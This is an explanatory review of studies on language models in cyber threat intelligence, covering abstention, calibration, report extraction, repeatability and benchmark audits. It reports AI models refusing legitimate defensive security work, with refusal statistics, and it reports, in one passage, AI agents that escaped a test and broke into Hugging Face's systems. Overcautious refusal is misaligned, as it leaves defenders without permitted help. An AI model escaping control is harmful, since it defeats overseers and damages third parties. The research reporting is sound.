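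ChatGPT-4 and Gemini-Pro did well on VOOD. Bhusal and colleagues attribute this to stronger safeguards in closed models, which companies offer only through their own services, but ChatGPT-3.5 is also closed and came last. Differences in how each developer trained its models after the initial training are a more likely cause.

The two scores are only informative together, because a program that abstained on everything would get 100% on VOOD and 0% on KCV. Even a model that does well on both may have learned just to abstain when no document is attached. The CVE numbers also contain the year 2024, so a model with information about its cutoff could abstain based on the year alone. A harder test would mix in famous older vulnerabilities such as Log4Shell, also without their records, and require the model to answer those and abstain on the others.

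VOOD also goes out of date. A model trained in 2025 may have learned what CVE-2024-0017 is, and then it should no longer abstain. This would be a good reason to leave VOOD out when testing newer models. In their audit of September 2026, Berriche and colleagues scored 2,502 SECURE questions in three tasks. That total equals the 2,036 multiple-choice questions plus one set of 466, so the audit included either KCV or VOOD but not both. They probably left out VOOD. Without it, a SECURE score does not directly measure abstention. Someone could renew VOOD with recent CVE records, as AthenaBench's program does for its own tasks.

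### A bias towards agreeing

When models failed to abstain on VOOD, they mostly labeled the statement true. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that the models were making up support for it or confusing the new vulnerability with an older one from their training data. An analyst who asks "This flaw needs no password, right?" may therefore get a yes that reflects only the wording of the question. Also asking about the opposite statement would expose some of these answers, since a model that agrees with both has no evidence for either.

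With the record supplied, a larger share of the errors were rejections, in which models judged true statements to be false. Bhusal and colleagues interpret this as poor use of the record. The comparison is less clear, however, because the two tasks define errors differently. In VOOD, any judgement is an error, so the errors show directly whether a model tends to accept or reject statements. In KCV, a model can wrongly reject only true statements and wrongly accept only false ones, so the balance of errors also depends on how many of the 466 statements are true.

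All seven models still accepted one false statement about CVE-2024-36039, a flaw in the database tool PyMySQL. It attributes the flaw to improper handling of values in JSON, a data format that pairs labels, called keys, with values. According to the vulnerability's record, the flaw comes from improper handling of the keys. People also found these questions difficult. The fourteen students and professionals who tried a sample averaged 68%, and six of the seven models scored higher than that on the full set.

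### What a model's stated confidence is worth

A model can answer a question it is unsure about, rather than decline it, if it can say how sure it is. Bhusal and colleagues tested this with ChatGPT-4 and Llama3-70B on the multiple-choice questions about CWE. They asked each model for an answer and the probability, from 0% to 100%, that it was correct. They repeated this at five settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's word choice is, and averaged the stated probabilities. They then sorted the answers into five groups by confidence and compared the groups' accuracy.

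Answers with lower stated confidence were less accurate, most clearly in the lowest-confidence groups, so stated confidence could help an analyst decide which answers to check first. But the same confidence figure can correspond to different levels of accuracy in different models. ChatGPT-4 consistently gave higher figures than Llama3-70B, although it did slightly worse on these questions in the main test (89.6% against 90.4%).

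A rule such as "answer only above 75% confidence" works as intended only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are correct. A model can be more confident in the answers that are more likely to be correct and still be poorly calibrated. A team could find a suitable cutoff for each model by testing it on questions with known answers, but would have to repeat the test after each change of model. Confidence computed from the probabilities a model assigns to its words is a separate measure and can differ from the confidence figure it writes.

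The test also used questions about a fairly stable catalogue, and the models answered most of them correctly. It did not include VOOD, so it does not show whether ChatGPT-3.5 would have stated low confidence about vulnerabilities it had never seen. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* found that models do not reliably act on the confidence they state, so software outside the model may have to apply the cutoff.

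### How often newer models guess

The models in SECURE are now more than two years old. The SimpleQA results for the four models of late 2025 are more recent, although they are not specific to security. They show roughly how often each model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it did not get a question right:

| Model | Guessed when it could not answer correctly |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97% |
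| Grok 4 | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48% |

The models ran on default settings and had no instruction to abstain when unsure.

Kalai and colleagues also compared two smaller OpenAI models on the same questions. The older, o4-mini, answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower. A ranking by accuracy would therefore put the less reliable model first.

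A model that seldom guesses when it doesn't know the answer can still make many errors if there are many answers it doesn't know. Claude Opus 4.5 guessed about half as often as Gemini 3 Pro when it did not have the right answer, but it knew far fewer of the answers and was wrong on 30% of all questions, compared with 28% for Gemini 3 Pro.

General tests also differ in what they count as abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (2025) has a language model judge each reply, and it accepts expressions of high uncertainty and objections to the question as well as "I don't know". By that rule, a heavily qualified guess at a threat group could pass as abstention, whereas SECURE asks for a single letter. The SimpleQA rates also don't transfer directly to CVE numbers, where it is especially easy to make up an answer in the correct format. A team would have to measure how often a model guesses on the kind of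 question the team asks.

### When a model refuses on safety grounds

A model may also decline because a request looks dangerous. A model that lacks a fact can answer once someone supplies the record, but giving more evidence to a model that refuses on safety grounds can make it more likely to refuse, because evidence of an attack contains the attacker's own commands.

Gemini refused 319 of 1,000 requests in SECURE's task of summarising risks in CISA advisories. Its safeguards flagged the requests as potentially harmful because they described vulnerabilities, although CISA had published the advisories to help defenders. These refusals do not measure Gemini's knowledge, so a benchmark should count them separately from errors and abstentions.

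Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The rate depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Making systems harder to attack | 43.8% |
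| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. They also refused more often when users suggested they were authorised, rejecting 21.8% of requests that mentioned a defensive role or the competition and 11.6% of those that did not. The requests with such a mention may have been riskier to begin with, but when Campbell and colleagues removed the mention and kept the task the same, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Attackers often claim to be authorised, so the models may have learned to associate the claim with attacks.

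The true refusal rates may be somewhat lower, because Campbell and colleagues searched for typical phrases to identify refusals and counted vague answers and advice to consult a professional among them.

Newer models have also refused defensive work, including during a real incident. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents turned out to be OpenAI models that had escaped a test. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face tried to use leading commercial models to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days. Fortune (2026)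 reported that Hugging Face later named Anthropic's Opus and Fable as the models that had refused much of the work.

Safeguards also interfered with a test that Cisco Talos, a security research group, described in August 2026. Talos asked models to decide whether a collection of logs was real or artificial. Safeguards blocked Fable on 21 of 31 attempts, including all eight at the highest reasoning effort, even though Talos used an account for which Anthropic relaxes the safeguards for security professionals, so Talos left Fable out of its comparison. Safeguards never blocked Claude Sonnet 5 at low or medium effort but blocked it five times at the highest. A team that tests a model at only one setting may therefore not learn how often it refuses at another.

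Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure before an incident, but says it does not oppose safeguards on commercial models. In a commentary on the Hugging Face case, Cisco Talos recommends measuring refusal rates and suggests software that automatically passes refused requests to a second model under the team's control. The second model may interpret a request differently from the first, and the team has to maintain both. The team would also need to test whether the second model abstains when the logs do not contain the answer, since a model that accepts every request may still guess.

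## Extracting facts from full threat reports, and asking twice

A vulnerability description is usually a few dozen words long, and nearly all of it concerns one flaw. A threat report can run to thousands of words and also discuss other groups, earlier campaigns and flaws the attackers never used. In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025) tested whether models could extract the facts of one attack from such reports. They also repeated questions to see whether the results changed, and compared one model's confidence with its accuracy.

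The study used an existing collection of 350 reports on 86 groups and their campaigns from 2008 to 2020. The reports averaged 3,009 words, and the longest had 21,569. Earlier extraction studies had mostly used sentences of about 20 words or paragraphs of about 100, and reported precision of 0.83 to 0.89.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 read each report in full and had to return:

- the group behind the attack
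- the campaign, meaning the group's name together with the date the campaign began
- the CVE numbers of the vulnerabilities the group exploited
- the attack vector, or way in, chosen from a fixed list that included "spear-phishing attachment", a malicious file in an email to a chosen victim

### How background turns into wrong answers

The hard part is separating the details of the attack being reported from what the report mentions in passing. In one example from Mezzi and colleagues, a model extracts everything correctly from a single paragraph but names extra groups and start dates when given the whole report. In another, a report on the group APT37 mentions both spear-phishing links and an unknown attack vector, and only the context shows that the links are the right answer.

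Suppose a group exploited one vulnerability and the report also mentions two from the group's past campaigns. A model that returns all three has a recall of 1, because it found the right vulnerability, but a precision of only 0.33.

These are the results when the prompt contained no worked examples:

| Precision / recall | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Mistral Large 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.89 / 0.89 |
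| Campaign | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.77 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.74 |
| Vulnerabilities | 0.67 / 0.87 | 0.69 / 0.90 | 0.72 / 0.90 |
| Attack vectors | 0.53 / 0.75 | 0.68 / 0.74 | 0.67 / 0.83 |

The models missed 10–13% of the exploited vulnerabilities, and about three in ten of those they named were not part of the campaign. A team that relied on these lists would leave some exploited vulnerabilities unpatched and spend time on others that the attackers had not used. Identifying campaigns was harder than identifying groups because the date also had to be right. When GPT-4o named the right group, it got the date wrong about one time in six.

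Models also report too many attack techniques. *Kitten or Panda?* (2025) gave GPT-4 a report on the Lyceum group with its table of ATT&CK techniques removed. GPT-4 listed eleven techniques, and seven were wrong.

### With the report and without it

In a second task, the models received only a group's name and a short description, and had to supply the rest from memory. Recall of the vulnerabilities the group had exploited was 0.06 for GPT-4o, 0.13 for Gemini and 0.17 for Mistral, compared with 0.87 to 0.90 when the models had a report to read. Most of the CVE numbers they gave were wrong, with a precision of 0.10 to 0.21. But they named the right country for 70–78% of the groups.

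The second task is harder because it covers a group's whole history, while the first covers only one campaign. But the performance gap is very large, and it fits the prediction that models recall identifiers poorly and do much better when given a document.

Gemini and Mistral probably misunderstood the labels when asked to classify the groups by type (such as criminal, nation-state actor or spy). They classified only 2% correctly, one of the lowest scores, but when the prompt included a few examples, Gemini's score rose to 54% and Mistral's to 36%. Examples about other groups could not have taught the models much about these ones. The labels also overlap, because many state groups spy. Mezzi and colleagues instead interpret the 2% score as an almost complete lack of knowledge.

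### Examples and fine-tuning

Mezzi and colleagues used 70% of the collection as a source of examples and for fine-tuning (further training on questions with known answers), and the other 30% for testing.

Adding examples to the extraction prompt lowered F1 in six of the twelve combinations of model and type of fact, raised it in five and left it unchanged in one. All three models improved on vulnerabilities, with Mistral's F1 rising from 0.80 to 0.85, and all three got worse at naming groups.

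Fine-tuning lowered F1 in ten of the twelve combinations. For instance, GPT-4o's score on groups fell from 0.87 to 0.68. The main exception was Gemini's score on attack vectors, which rose from 0.71 to 0.87.

Some of these figures are doubtful. The fine-tuned GPT-4o and Mistral have identical scores for every type of fact in both tasks. This is very unlikely for two models from different companies, so someone may have copied one set of results by mistake.

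The memory scores with and without examples also seem to cover different numbers of groups. Most of the scores with examples for country, type and goals are multiples of 0.04, as they would be with 25 groups, but the scores without examples include a 0.02, which is impossible with 25 groups. Mistral's drop on countries from 0.78 to 0.64 may therefore be partly due to which groups were tested.

### Is length the cause?

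Mezzi and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and earlier ones to the length and complexity of real reports. However, they did not test the same reports at different lengths, and the earlier studies used different models, extracted different facts and scored answers differently.

The scoring rule alone can change the results considerably. Hakim and Song (2026), in *Ranked by the Matcher*, scored the same set of extracted statements under several rules and got F1 values from 0.16 to 0.70. The rules differ, for example, on whether "APT29 uses Cobalt Strike" matches "APT29 deployed Cobalt Strike Beacon". One of the earlier studies in Mezzi and colleagues' comparison reported a precision of 0.88 on paragraphs. According to Hakim and Song, that study accepted answers that were similar enough to the expected ones but didn't state the threshold.

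Other evidence on length is mixed. Jin and Shin (2026) report in *ARBITRA* that modern models perform noticeably worse when they read a full report in a single pass. But in *Beyond Single Reports*, Haque, Hamer and colleagues (2026) tested 29 extraction methods on 90 reports about three major attacks, and the reports that contributed the most correct ATT&CK techniques were usually longer than the rest. Longer reports also contain more techniques to find, and this comparison ranked reports only by correct answers. Longer reports may therefore produce both more correct facts and more false ones.

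### Newer models on the same reports

Qian (2026), in *From Unreliable to Usable*, repeated the extraction test on the same reports in October 2026, using two inexpensive models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, and the more powerful GPT-6.1-Sol. Their recall of vulnerabilities was 0.86, 0.88 and 0.90 respectively, almost the same as the 2024 models'.

Precision on vulnerabilities was only 0.06 to 0.07, but this is not comparable with Mezzi and colleagues' 0.67 to 0.72, because Qian counted every vulnerability a model extracted, while the answer key listed only the main ones. GLM extracted an average of 15.1 vulnerabilities per report, and the key had at most two. Limiting DeepSeek to three answers raised its precision from 0.06 to 0.38.

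Qian's main contribution is an estimate of what the extracted facts were:

| What the model extracted | Share |
|---|---|
| Background that the report mentions but that does not belong to this attack | 65.6% |
| Relevant to the attack, but missing from the answer key | 19.9% |
| Correct | 10.0% |
| In the answer key, but judged not to belong to this attack | 2.7% |
| No support in the report | 1.2% |
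| Other | 0.6% |

Qian describes these as shares of the false positives, but they add up to 100% only if the correct answers are included. Among the errors alone, background mentions make up closer to 75%. Two language models labelled the 360 facts behind this estimate and a third settled disagreements, so the exact figures are uncertain, but invented facts were clearly rare. In most errors, the tested models copied real names and numbers from the report but attached them to the wrong attack, which is a misreading of the document rather than a failure of memory.

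Other errors are near misses. *CortexCTI* (2026) sorted GPT-5.4-mini's mistakes by hand and found that more than half of the model's 63 wrong ATT&CK techniques were closely related to the right one, for example as a broader or narrower version of it.

Models are more dependable when an analyst has already picked out the facts. Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026), in *A SoK for SoCs*, tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2. All three preserved an analyst's findings when converting them to STIX, a standard format for sharing threat information, but they found only a fraction of the signs of an attack when they searched the raw evidence themselves.

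### Asking the same question ten times

An analyst who asks twice and gets two different CVE numbers does not know which flaw to fix. Mezzi and colleagues use this example to explain why consistency matters. They measured it as follows:

1. Each model answered the same questions ten times. The temperature was zero and the random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices, was fixed. These settings should make the answers as repeatable as possible.
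2. Each run received a precision, a recall and an F1 score, giving ten values of each.
3. A program drew values at random from the ten, with repeats allowed, and averaged them.
4. It did this many times and took the 5th and 95th percentiles of the averages as the two ends of an interval. Statisticians call this method bootstrapping.

If all ten runs have the same score, the interval has a width of zero. Mezzi and colleagues report a maximum width of 0.02 for extraction, although one of their published intervals is 0.03 wide. For answers from memory, the widest interval was 0.06, for Gemini's recall of vulnerabilities (0.19 to 0.25). These intervals cover only the models that were given examples or fine-tuned.

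These differences are small, so inconsistency is the weakest evidence that the models are unreliable. Even if Gemini had given the same answers every time, it would still have missed at least three quarters of the vulnerabilities.

However, the intervals describe the average of ten runs, and a single run can vary more. If each random draw in step 3 contained ten values, individual runs typically differed from the average by about the width of the interval, such as 0.06 or 0.02. GPT-4o's main result for campaigns with examples, 0.72, lies outside its interval of 0.69 to 0.70.

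A model's score can also stay the same while its answers change. For example, a model might extract the right vulnerability from report A but not from report B, then do the reverse the next time. It would score 50% in both runs, even though both answers changed. *LLM4Trust* (2026), on a different task, measures the share of questions for which repeated runs do not all produce the same answer, which would detect this. An analyst cannot tell from Mezzi and colleagues' intervals how often asking twice about the same report would produce two different CVE numbers.

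Later work confirms that identical settings do not guarantee identical answers. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) notes that companies change the systems behind their models without notice, and that even models run on a researcher's own computer can give varying answers. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), no model gave consistent results across three rounds of searching for vulnerabilities, though Gemini came close. Some newer models do not allow the most repeatable setting. According to *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), GPT-5-mini, for example, does not let users choose the temperature, so nobody can repeat Mezzi and colleagues' test on it exactly.

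### Two measures of calibration

Mezzi and colleagues calculated GPT-4o's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the pieces of text in its answer, without asking it to state a percentage. For each fact, they multiplied the probabilities of all its pieces, then used two measures to compare the result with the model's accuracy.

For expected calibration error (ECE), a program sorts answers into groups by confidence. It takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and averages the gaps according to the size of the groups:

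ECE = sum of (share of answers in group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

The Brier score looks at each answer separately, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

Brier score = average of (confidence − result)²

Zero is the best value for both. Suppose a model extracts ten CVE numbers. It has 90% confidence in five of them and 60% in the other five, and three in each group are correct. The gap is 0.3 in the first group and zero in the second, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. The Brier score is:

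(3 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.9² + 3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6²) ÷ 10 = 0.285

If the model gave all ten answers 60% confidence, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would not help tell right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score would still be 0.24, because it also depends on how well confidence separates the two.

These are GPT-4o's calibration errors:

| ECE | No examples | With examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
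| Group, from the report | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Campaign, from the report | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Vulnerabilities, from the report | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Attack vectors, from the report | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Country, from memory | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Vulnerabilities, from memory | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.91 |
| Attack vectors, from memory | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Without examples, GPT-4o's confidence in the vulnerabilities it extracted was off by 28 percentage points on average. Its Brier score was 0.32, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every answer a confidence of 50%. A security team that automatically accepted high-confidence answers would have little protection against errors.

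Mezzi and colleagues call the models overconfident, but neither measure shows whether confidence was too high or too low. Multiplying probabilities can make long answers look uncertain. Ten pieces of text with a probability of 97% each give a combined confidence of only 74%. In the worst case, though, confidence was clearly too high. The fine-tuned GPT-4o recalled none of the exploited vulnerabilities from memory, so its ECE of 0.91 means that its average confidence was about 91%.

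This part of the study covers only GPT-4o, because the other two models did not provide the necessary probabilities. Qian's results suggest that newer models have similar problems, at least with the confidence they state in words. For vulnerabilities, the ECE of stated confidence was between 0.84 and 0.94. The strict answer key explains some of this error, since a model can correctly say that a report mentions a vulnerability and still lose credit. But Qian found that stated confidence was still too high under the more detailed labels.

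### Repetition as a guide to what to check

Variation between runs can also help measure confidence. Qian had the models repeat each extraction five times at a higher temperature and scored each fact by the share of runs that returned it. For vulnerabilities, this reduced the ECE to between 0.16 and 0.21.

The method also helped to decide what to check first. In a simulation, a reviewer who checked only the 20% of extracted vulnerabilities that recurred most often would have found 96% of the correct ones. It worked less well for groups, where 11 of the first 13 names to check were wrong.

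A fact can recur in every run and still be false. Qian tested this by adding one invented sentence to each of 45 reports:

| Added sentence | Error | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that the attackers used another vulnerability | Model accepts it | 95.6% | 100% |
| Claims that another organisation was responsible | Model accepts it | 73.3% | 95.6% |
| Retracts the true vulnerability | Model drops it | 34.1% | 76.2% |
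| Mentions a vulnerability and says it is unrelated | Model links it to the attack | 26.7% | 4.5% |

A person with only the altered report might well believe it too, so the first three results are not really reading errors. They show that neither the model's confidence nor repeating the question can reveal a mistake in the source report. An analyst would have to compare that report with another one.

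The last result is a real misreading, and DeepSeek made it in more than a quarter of the reports. Because Qian changed only one sentence, this is better evidence that background material causes false positives than Mezzi and colleagues' comparison with earlier studies. It also suggests that irrelevant names and numbers can cause errors in reports of any length.

### Five models and fifty professionals

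Consistency is harder to judge when a question has no official answer. Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, had 50 professionals and five models rate the risk of working with a fictional business partner, using its answers to 18 questions. The researchers based the questions on the CIS Controls, a list of recommended security practices from the Center for Internet Security, and wrote mostly reassuring answers. The professionals and models rated each answer from 0 (low risk) to 10 (high risk). Each model did this in five separate conversations, and the researchers averaged its ratings.

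| Partner's answer | People | ChatGPT 5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware inventory is about 98% complete | 3.7 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Software inventory is 85% complete and updated by hand | 5.5 | 5.3 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Vulnerability scans take place monthly | 4.5 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Staff have security training once a year | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
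| Average of all 18 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

The models and people largely rated the same answers as most worrying, with a correlation of 0.81 between their average ratings. But the models' ratings were lower overall, averaging 1.94 compared with 3.60 for people. This is the opposite of the models' tendency to rate individual vulnerabilities too high. One possible reason is that the models treated the partner's assurances as true, while people with experience of such questionnaires were more sceptical.

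Pinto and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate risk. This conclusion assumes the professionals were right, but they disagreed widely, with an average standard deviation of 2.44 points. The 32 senior professionals and experts gave an average rating of 3.87, and the other 18 participants gave 3.12. ChatGPT's average of 2.92 was not significantly different from the less experienced group's.

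The researchers report that each model was consistent across its five conversations, but they publish only the averages. Some ratings must have changed between conversations, because five identical whole-number ratings cannot average 1.6. Ratings often differed more from one model to another. ChatGPT gave the monthly vulnerability scans an average risk of 4.6 and Llama gave them 1.8, so a company that asked only Llama, however many times, would not learn that another model rated the risk more than twice as high.

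## Audits of the benchmarks

A benchmark score depends on how the tester runs the benchmark as well as on the model. In September 2026, Berriche and colleagues at the Qatar Computing Research Institute published an audit of eight security benchmarks. They ran ten models (two commercial, four general open-weight, and four with extra training in security) on 48,662 questions in 23 tasks. They found that a single choice about the set-up could change a model's score by more than 80 percentage points.

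The audit covered CTIBench, AthenaBench, SECURE, SecEval, SecBench and CyberMetric. It also covered RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 multiple-choice questions, and the 100 computer security questions in MMLU, a general benchmark of exam questions.

### Five stages behind a score

Berriche and colleagues describe a score as the result of five stages, each of which works on the output of the one before:

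score = aggregation(scoring(inference(model, prompt(dataset))))

In CTIBench's weakness task, the stages work like this:

1. The dataset supplies 1,000 vulnerability descriptions and their official CWE numbers.
2. The prompt tells the model to put only the CWE number on the last line of its answer.
3. During inference, the model writes its answer. Settings control how long the answer can be, how random the wording is and where the text stops.
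4. For scoring, a program looks for a CWE number in the answer and compares it with the official one.
5. Aggregation turns the 1,000 results into a percentage.

A fault at any stage can change the score even when the model stays the same. Testers also often have to guess the right settings. The audit looked at nine settings for each of the eight benchmarks, 72 in total. The documentation did not specify 36 of them and conflicted with the published material on another eight. For example, CyberMetric's paper gives a temperature of 1.0, but its program does not set one. Primus-Merged, a security model, scored 17.2% with the program's defaults and 57.2% with the paper's settings.

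The researchers measured the effects of such faults in two main ways. In re-scoring, they kept a model's stored answers and changed only a later stage, such as the rule for finding the answer in the text, so any difference in the score comes from that change. In re-generation, they changed an earlier stage, such as the prompt or the length limit, and had the model answer again. Re-generation is less exact because a model may give different answers for other reasons, such as a company having updated it since the first run.

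They found 15 types of fault. Every benchmark had at least two of them, and CTIBench had eight.

### Four faults and their effects

RedSage-Bench's program ends an answer at the first line break. This works for a model that replies with a single letter, but Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first, so the first line break comes before its answer. The program recorded no answer, and the model scored 0.0%. Berriche and colleagues removed the rule, let the model finish its reasoning and deleted the reasoning before marking. Qwen3.6's average score rose to 85.9%.

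SecEval limits answers to five tokens (words or pieces of words), which is enough for a few letters. But the Microsoft service the researchers used to run GPT-5.4 does not accept a limit below 16, so it rejected all 2,189 requests. The benchmark's program saved the error messages as answers and searched them for the letters A to D. A few of the letters it found happened to be correct, which gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

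In CTIBench's weakness task, the program leaves out answers in which it cannot find a CWE number. Gemma-4 produced only two readable answers to the 1,000 questions, and both were correct. Its score therefore depends entirely on what the program divides by:

- correct ÷ readable answers = 2 ÷ 2 = 100%
- correct ÷ all questions = 2 ÷ 1,000 = 0.2%

Neither figure is a good measure of Gemma-4's knowledge of weaknesses. Some of its answers were just one meaningless number repeated over and over, and it scored 70.9% with a corrected set-up.

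A score of 0.3% or 100% is easy to question, but the same rule for unreadable answers can also produce scores that look plausible to a reader who sees only one of them. On CTIBench's multiple-choice questions, RedSage-Qwen3 scored 67.6% when unreadable answers were left out and 49.8% when they were counted as wrong.

AthenaBench's severity task also leaves unreadable answers out of the score. When Berriche and colleagues gave these answers the largest possible error instead, scores fell by up to 85.4 points, with a median drop of 55.9. Leaving them out may help explain why weak models such as Qwen3-4B did so well on severity in AthenaBench's original results.

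Scores for naming threat groups depend on which names earn credit. One CTIBench report describes a phishing campaign that used a file on Indian Army recruitment. The expected answer was SideCopy, but Llama-3.3 answered Transparent Tribe, which is wrong under CTIBench's strict rule and "plausible" under its lenient one. Llama-3.3's answers for all 50 reports scored 44% under the strict rule and 70% under the lenient one.

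The largest gap between attribution scores in the audit is 70 points, between Llama-3.3's lenient score on CTIBench and its 0% on AthenaBench. The scoring rules cannot explain the whole gap, because the two benchmarks also use different reports. When the same rules were applied to both, Llama-3.3 scored 38% on CTIBench and 18% on AthenaBench, a gap of 20 points. GPT-5.4's gap shrank only from 53 points to 40, so most of it seems to come from the reports.

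### Checking the answer keys

Berriche and colleagues also looked for wrong gold labels. They flagged the 1,140 questions on which at least half of the models with readable answers agreed on an answer other than the official one. GPT-5.4 then checked 998 of them by searching authoritative sources such as the NVD, MITRE's catalogues and internet standards.

| Result of the check | Questions | Share |
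|---|---|---|
| The official label is right | 653 | 65.4% |
| The official label is wrong and the models' answer is right | 238 | 23.8% |
| Both are wrong | 16 | 1.6% |
| Uncertain | 91 | 9.1% |

One clear error is in a RedSage-Bench question about the total length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data. The answer is 52 bytes, but the benchmark lists 60 as correct.

Other cases are closer to disagreements between experts. For CVE-2021-42141, CTIBench uses the assessment by NIST, which rated the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability as high. In the same NVD record, CISA listed damage only to availability. GPT-5.4 agreed with CISA's assessment because the description mentions only denial of service, so it marked the benchmark's label as wrong.

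The researchers checked only questions on which many models disagreed with the label, so the 23.8% is not the error rate of the benchmarks. The 254 questions with wrong labels make up about 0.5% of all questions in the audit. The true share could well be higher, since the method misses a wrong label if most models give the same wrong answer or if their answers are too varied. Two people reviewed 50 of GPT-5.4's decisions and confirmed 46. Two of the other four were mistakes, and the sources did not settle the remaining two.

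AthenaBench had 795 flagged questions, SecEval had 216 and CyberMetric had none. In this audit, the label was usually right even when most models rejected it, though such labels are still worth checking.

### Scores under the same rules

To compare models more fairly, Berriche and colleagues ran all the benchmarks again with standardised settings. They counted unreadable answers as wrong and had GPT-5.4 mark the answers, so that a correct answer in an unexpected format still earned credit. The questions and official answers stayed the same. These are the results for the two commercial models, from May 2026:

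| Task | GPT-5.4, original | GPT-5.4, standardised | Claude Sonnet 4.6, original | Claude Sonnet 4.6, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU security questions | 74.0% | 87.0% | 70.0% | 90.0% |
| SecEval | 0.3% | 82.0% | 78.0% | 71.8% |
| SecBench | 84.6% | 87.7% | 85.2% | 89.7% |
| CyberMetric | 96.0% | 96.0% | 96.8% | 96.2% |
| RedSage-Bench (average of five tasks) | 90.2% | 90.1% | 90.9% | 91.1% |
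| SECURE: ATT&CK questions | 93.3% | 93.1% | 94.2% | 94.1% |
| SECURE: CWE questions | 94.3% | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| SECURE: statements with the CVE record | 87.8% | 88.4% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| CTIBench: multiple choice | 78.3% | 78.5% | 83.6% | 84.1% |
| CTIBench: weaknesses | 74.0% | 74.2% | 75.5% | 75.4% |
| CTIBench: severity (average error in points) | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| CTIBench: lists of techniques | 5.0% | 5.0% | 8.3% | 6.7% |
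| CTIBench: threat groups | 86.0% | 70.0% | 94.0% | 82.0% |
| AthenaBench: multiple choice | 91.3% | 91.0% | 92.5% | 92.8% |
| AthenaBench: weaknesses | 71.0% | 71.5% | 73.7% | 73.6% |
| AthenaBench: severity | 85.8% | 85.7% | 88.6% | 88.7% |
| AthenaBench: techniques | 68.6% | 66.4% | 82.2% | 79.2% |
| AthenaBench: threat groups | 33.0% | 30.0% | 47.0% | 42.0% |
| AthenaBench: mitigations (F1 × 100) | 40.7 | 41.4 | 60.1 | 59.6 |

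The original CTIBench scores for threat groups include credit for related groups, and the standardised ones do not.

Most of these scores changed by less than a point, which suggests that both models usually answered in a form the original programs could read. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better on 20 of the 23 tasks, tied on two and did worse only on SecEval. Some of its leads are too small to mean much. It leads by one question on CyberMetric and by two points on SecBench, where the margins of error overlap.

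*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Both models scored 88.4% at judging statements with the CVE record provided, barely above ChatGPT-4's 87.6% in 2024. Faulty labels may explain some of the remaining errors. For example, SECURE labels as true a statement that CVE-2024-5048, a flaw in a student management system, could let an attacker run code remotely, but GPT-5.4's check found no support for this in the official record.

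The audit left out SECURE's matching test of abstention.

### How the rankings changed

Standardised settings moved nine of the ten models, all except GPT-5.4, by at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. Gemma-4 rose by three to seven places on each of the eight benchmarks.

The correlation between the original and standardised rankings was −0.47 on MMLU's security questions, which means that the order tended to reverse. It was 0.03 on SecEval and between 0.42 and 0.73 on the other six benchmarks.

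To check whether the choice of questions could explain these changes, Berriche and colleagues drew 5,000 random samples from each benchmark's questions and ranked the models again on each sample. Every move of three or more places went in the same direction in at least 97.7% of the samples. The newline fault did not inflate the changes either, because the original ranking for RedSage-Bench used Qwen3.6's scores without that rule.

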